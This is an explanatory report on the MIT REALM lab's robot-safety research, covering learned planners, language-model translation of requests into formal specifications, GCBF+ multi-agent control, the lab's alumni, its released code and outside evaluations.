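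In operation, the robot executes only the first command, and the network then plans again from the new state. If the predicted trajectory violates the formula, a backup policy tries short sequences of commands from a coarse set of options, lets the network continue from the end of each, and picks the trajectory with the highest score. If none satisfies the whole formula, the policy looks for one that satisfies at least the safety requirements, even if it misses the deadline. In a ship-steering test with larger obstacles than in training, the backup raised the safety rate from 6% to 100%. The search takes much more computation as the sequences get longer, because five options at each of ten steps make nearly ten million sequences.

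The six test tasks were driving through intersections, a reach-and-avoid game, steering a ship past obstacles, keeping a ship near the centre of a river, sending a battery-powered robot between destinations and chargers, and moving a robot arm. With its backup, the method was the most accurate on the last three. On the others, it matched the best RL method or came within 2% of it. Without the backup, it ran 10 to 100 times faster than classical planners, but only about three times faster with the backup.

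Each of these networks handles one formula with adjustable details, such as an obstacle's position, and must be retrained for a new kind of task. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) takes the formula itself as an input. A graph neural network reads the formula as a tree of operators, and a second network turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. Meng and Fan trained the system on 200,000 formulas across five simulated environments, with example solutions from existing planners. The formulas covered four patterns: reaching one goal, reaching some of several goals, visiting goals in a fixed order, and visiting some goals before others. On a seven-joint arm, the fast version of the system planned 124 times faster than a gradient-based planner and 61 times faster than a sampling-based one, and it satisfied more formulas than either.

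The method is less reliable on new formulas. In the simulated car environment, its success rate was 97% on formulas from the training set and 45% on unseen ones, even though it generates 1,024 trajectories for each formula and keeps the best. Formulas with several goals caused most of the difficulty. Meng and Fan acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to produce a correct plan, and they call for a safety filter or backup policy on real robots. A planner with a model of the robot can still detect many failures by computing the robustness score before the robot moves.

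### From plain English to a formal problem

Few people can write signal temporal logic (STL), so in research led by Yongchao Chen and Yilun Hao, a language model translates a request into a formal problem, and conventional software solves or checks it.

*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) applied this to robots moving around a two-dimensional map. The language model turns the instruction into an STL formula, and a rule-based checker sends back any grammatical errors for the model to correct. A planner that Fan had developed with Sun, Mitra and another colleague then computes a timed route. The language model compares the planned sequence of places and times with the original instruction, and revises the formula if they don't match.

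The team compared this with two more direct uses of a language model: writing the whole trajectory, and listing subtasks for the planner to carry out one by one. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4, using the best version tested for the subtask method.

| Task | Model writes trajectory | Model lists subtasks | Model writes STL, no corrections | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, no strict time limit | 9.5% | 92% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
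| House, strict time limit | 9.5% | 49% | 42% | 82% |
| Keys and doors | 0% | 0% | 42.7% | 87.7% |
| Team gathers ingredients | 5% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| Team collects and sends data | 0% | 0% | 46% | 79% |
| Team passes a bottleneck | 6% | 47% | 95% | 100% |

On the easiest task, listing subtasks worked better than translation, because the robot could travel directly between any two places and translation only added a chance of error. With a strict time limit, translation worked better. The corrections nearly doubled AutoTAMP's success rate on both house tasks. Planning could be slow, and the team counted any case that took more than 90 minutes as a failure. In demonstrations on real wheeled robots, the team added a CBF to prevent collisions.

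Hao's travel planner, described in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), uses the same division of labour. The language model writes code that expresses the traveller's budget, dates and preferences as constraints. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searches for a plan that satisfies all of them, and can prove that none exists. On the TravelPlanner benchmark, the first version of Hao's system succeeded on 97% of requests, whereas language models alone had succeeded on at most 0.6% in an earlier study. The comparison favours Hao's system somewhat, because the team wrote worked examples for travel planning and tuned the prompt on the benchmark's training requests.

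Chen's *CodeSteer* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies a looser version of the idea to 37 reasoning and planning tasks. It guides a language model in choosing whether to write and run code or reason in words. This guidance raised GPT-4o's average normalized score from 53.3 to 86.4. Without it, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, scored 82.7 and 76.8. Running code avoids mistakes in arithmetic and search, but unlike Z3, it doesn't prove that the answer satisfies the constraints.

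These scores date from 2023 to early 2025, so they don't show how unaided models perform in 2026. The advantage was already shrinking, since o1 finished within four points of the guided GPT-4o. The stronger argument for a solver is that its answer provably satisfies the constraints it is given, however good the language model is.

That proof does not cover the translation. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel under $150 a night, and the model writes a limit of $150 for the whole stay. The solver will return a plan that meets the wrong limit, or correctly prove that no such plan exists. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect translations caused most of the failures in methods that used STL. Replacing GPT-4 as the translator with a smaller model trained on 30,000 examples barely changed the results. A traveller may notice the mistake when reading the itinerary, but someone has to check a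 robot's formula or route against the request before the robot moves. AutoTAMP leaves this check to a language model, which can misread the request again.

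## Where have its students gone, and who uses its work?

REALM is too young to have many graduates. In May 2026 its alumni table listed twelve people above undergraduate level. Only one, Charles Dawson, had been a PhD student of the lab itself. Seven were visiting students, three were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Four of the lab's other main student authors appeared to be still working on their doctorates, and a fifth, Zengyi Qin, was not listed in the table.

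### Dawson and Qin

Dawson left in 2024 for a US Department of Energy fellowship. As of January 2026, Dawson's stated aim on their home page is to use robots to fight climate change, and a footnote there counts power grids and buildings as robots. Dawson developed a strategy for the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources on shifting when customers use electricity and on virtual power plants, which coordinate many small devices, such as home batteries, to act as one power station. Dawson also worked with utilities, solar developers and public advocates on reforms to grid planning and to the rules for connecting renewable energy. The only robotics job listed on the page is a three-month project at Marble Technologies, where Dawson led the design of a pick-and-place system for food processing.

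Before the move, Dawson had already worked on electricity networks at REALM, writing a solver for running them so that they can withstand equipment failures. Dawson reports that it made simulated outages ten times less frequent than the best earlier methods did. The solver is close to the failure search in RADIUM. In the new field, Dawson has continued the lab's work on risk but not its work on certificates.

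Qin's home page lists six papers with Fan, all from 2021 and 2022. They include the 2021 paper on barrier certificates for large groups of drones, and SABLAS, a method for learning a CBF when the machine's equations are unavailable. The page also lists an "MIT PhD" but no department, year or adviser, so neither it nor the papers establish that Fan supervised the doctorate.

Since then Qin has worked on generative AI. In January 2024 Qin's team released OpenVoice, which copies a person's voice and uses it to speak in other styles and languages. JetMoE-8B, a language model that cost less than $100,000 to train and outperformed Meta's LLaMA2-7B, followed in April. Qin also co-founded MyShell, a platform for building AI agents. It had 6 million users by January 2026, and its cryptocurrency token has traded on major exchanges since February 2025.

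Qin's next company, OpenAGI, launched publicly in December 2025 with Lux, a model that operates a computer using images of the screen. OpenAGI reports in *Introducing Lux, the World's Best Foundation Computer-Use Model* (2025) that Lux scored 83.6 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of more than 300 web tasks, compared with 69.0 for Google's model and 61.3 for OpenAI's Operator. Those rivals are now at least a year old. Qin does not describe any of these products as using safety certificates.

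### So, Zhang, Chen and Meng

In February 2026 So was in the fourth year of a PhD under Fan and was looking for a summer internship. He had spent the previous summer at Meta's FAIR laboratory, fine-tuning generative models that produce discrete symbols, including diffusion-based language models. He had three papers at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, one of them with his Meta mentors. MIT School of Engineering's *Oswin So* still described him as a PhD candidate in August 2026, with a fellowship from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB. His fellowship project aims to provide safety guarantees that hold even when the model of the machine contains errors. So and colleagues had acknowledged that such errors were a weakness of their learned filter.

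Songyuan Zhang was also still a doctoral student in September 2025, the date of the last news item on Zhang's home page. Zhang had just won an Amazon AI fellowship for 2025–26 and had a paper on combining CBFs with RL for teams accepted at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. In January 2026 ICLR accepted another paper, on RL from recorded data, with Zhang as first author and Fan as last, so their collaboration had continued at least until then.

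Yongchao Chen is a Harvard student who does much of their research at MIT. In December 2025, Chen's home page listed three advisers: Fan and Nicholas Roy at MIT, and Na Li at Harvard. Chen was then a fourth-year student interning at Google Research, and had spent the summer of 2024 at Microsoft Research.

Yue Meng's current status is the hardest to determine. In mid-2026, Meng's home page and department profile both read "5th year". But the home page lists no paper after 2024, not even TeLoGraF, and Meng was already publishing with Fan in 2021, so the fifth year was probably 2024–25. Meng was not in the alumni table in May 2026, which weakly suggests that Meng had not yet left.

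### Postdocs and visitors

Kunal Garg, a co-author of both GCBF papers, left in 2024 and became an assistant professor at Arizona State University. Of the alumni in the table, he is in the best position to carry the lab's approach into a new research group.

Three others joined companies. Kwesi Rutledge, who co-wrote the paper on learning a CBF from the worst future violation, became a controls engineer at Aescape, which makes massage robots. Weichao Zhou went to Amazon as an applied scientist. Ji Yin, who visited in 2025 and wrote a paper with So on combining neural CBFs with model predictive control, went to the warehouse automation company Symbotic. Their job titles are close to the lab's subject, but it isn't clear from them whether any of the three uses barrier functions at work.

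Most of the remaining visitors continued their studies. Laurin Ludmann, Luzia Knoedler, Laura Lützow and Chenning Yu started or returned to doctoral programmes in Stuttgart, Delft, Munich and San Diego, and Ronald Garcia went on to a master's at Johns Hopkins. Rujul Gandhi, the master's graduate, took a research post at the University of California, San Francisco.

### What the lab has released

MIT REALM's GitHub organisation had 172 followers in July 2026. Its most popular repository is neural_clbf, a toolkit for training the combined safety and stability certificates that Dawson, Qin, Gao and Fan introduced in 2021. In late February 2025 it had 148 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 47 forks, which are copies that others can modify. The GCBF+ repository had 53 stars and 14 forks. These numbers are modest compared with the roughly 36,000 stars for Qin's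 OpenVoice, but typical of code that mainly interests other researchers.

GCBF+ has an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code, including in commercial products. It uses JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. The earlier version, *GCBF-PyTorch*, displays no licence, so outsiders have no explicit permission to build on it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, partly supported the developers.

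That earlier repository contains most of what a reader needs to repeat the experiments. It includes three simulated environments, the training settings, trained models, and scripts that report the safety rate and the share of agents that reach their goals. One command trains a controller for 16 agents over 500,000 steps, as in the paper. Users can also train the lab's 2021 method to rerun that comparison.

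However, some of the lab's code depends on old software. The code for *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* calls for Python 3.6, which stopped receiving security updates in 2021. Oswin So and colleagues warn that their code for learning CBFs uses a "quite old" version of JAX. Users can usually install old versions alongside new ones, but connecting the code to a current robot or simulator takes extra work.

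The lab's language-model research has reached more people, at least by downloads. Chen's R1-Code-Interpreter, a set of models trained to reason by writing and running code, had more than 170,000 downloads between May and December 2025. SymBench, the collection of tasks behind CodeSteer, had more than 20,000, and the CodeSteer model had about 2,000. These counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users is smaller.

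### How GCBF+ performs in other hands

The most detailed outside test of GCBF+ comes from the National University of Singapore. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method. They trained both methods with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, the same numbers the MIT team used, and tested them on two of the same simulated machines: a point that accelerates in two dimensions and the Crazyflie drone.

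In three scenes with four agents and four obstacles in a 2 m square, GCBF+ left an agent stuck in two and caused a collision with an obstacle in the third. The new method brought every agent to its goal. The team then ran 256 and 1,024 agents in a fixed area with more and more obstacles, testing 32 random arrangements for each setting. GCBF+ had a lower safety rate than the new method, and fewer of its agents reached their goals safely. The gap widened as obstacles were added, because GCBF+ quickly got worse. Zhang and colleagues had found that GCBF+ performed much better than RL methods, so its advantage depends on the competing method and on how cluttered the scene is.

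Wang and colleagues trace the failures to the simple goal-seeking controller used in training GCBF+. The safety filter corrects this controller's commands only for the present moment. If a wall stands between a drone and its goal, the controller keeps pushing the drone towards the wall and the filter keeps cancelling the push, but neither makes the drone back up and go around.

Their alternative replaces the simple controller with a learned function V, an estimate of the total future cost of getting to the goal. The command is

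u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V − λ∇h),

where g describes how commands affect the machine, R sets the price of control effort and h is the graph CBF. The first term drives the agent towards its goal and the second pushes it away from danger. The multiplier λ decides how much the second term counts. It is zero whenever the goal-seeking command already satisfies the CBF condition. Otherwise it is just large enough to restore the condition. Suppose the goal-seeking command would make h fall 0.5 per second faster than the condition allows, and each unit of λ slows the fall by 0.25 per second. Then λ is 2.

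If the neighbours' actions are taken as given, this calculation is itself a safety filter. The important changes are therefore in the controller being filtered and in the training of the final network, which learns to keep making progress towards the goal as well as to imitate the filtered command. Wang and colleagues keep much of the lab's design, including the graph CBF and the GCBF+ procedure for labelling safe and unsafe states, and their controller is about the same size.

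Their theorem is stronger than the lab's because it guarantees that every agent reaches its goal as well as staying safe. But it assumes an optimal V that depends only on where an agent is relative to its goal, when the true cost of getting there also depends on the obstacles in between. The experiments are better evidence, though the team was comparing its own method with a rival, and the main simulations leave out the lab's two newer multi-agent methods, which the team criticises in the paper's introduction. In flight tests with up to eight Crazyflie drones, the new controller got them around long and concave obstacles and past a large moving one, but these tests did not compare it with GCBF+.

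The deadlock problem also affects people who use GCBF+ as a component. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) describes a planner for teams with timed tasks that relies on GCBF+ to control the agents. The paper leaves obstacles out of its tests of larger groups, citing deadlocks as a known limitation. GCBF+ was evidently good enough at keeping agents apart from one another, which is a narrower job than navigating a cluttered building.

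Two other lines of research relax some of the method's assumptions. GCBF+ trains one network for identical agents. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends graph CBFs to teams of different robots. It cites both of the lab's GCBF papers and another 2026 variant for mixed teams.

The other assumption concerns communication. In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2025) studied robots that receive one another's information late, as happens underwater or in caves. Like GCBF+, their method uses graph neural networks to learn distributed controllers with a barrier function. They found that ignoring the delays during learning can severely degrade safety, and they added a predictor to address this. They did not measure GCBF+ directly, but a drone that reacts to where its neighbour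 was half a second ago would face the same difficulty with any network.

These papers show that researchers can get GCBF+ working and find it worth comparing against. They use different scenes and measures, so they do not independently confirm the original success rates. They also do not show commercial use. The lab has done research with Ford, but neither the lab's GitHub page nor its GCBF+ paper mentions an industrial deployment.

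### University publicity and outside reporting

Most of the lab's press coverage comes from MIT. MIT News, the university's news office, covered the simulated jet research in 2023 and GCBF+ on 31 January 2025, and has also covered CodeSteer and the travel planner. The aeronautics department's website features *Discrete GCBF proximal policy optimization for multi-agent safe optimal control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), with a short introduction above the abstract. These articles help show what the researchers think is important, but they are not independent assessments, because a university has an interest in presenting its research well.

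Fan's article in Machine Design appeared outside MIT, but she wrote it herself. VentureBeat's *OpenAGI emerges from stealth with an AI agent* is outside reporting and includes an interview with Qin, a former member of the group, but it is about Lux. The student paper award from Robotics: Science and Systems is better evidence than any of these stories of how people with no stake in the lab's control methods judge them, since the conference chose the paper from work submitted by many universities. The Singapore comparison appeared at the same conference a year later.
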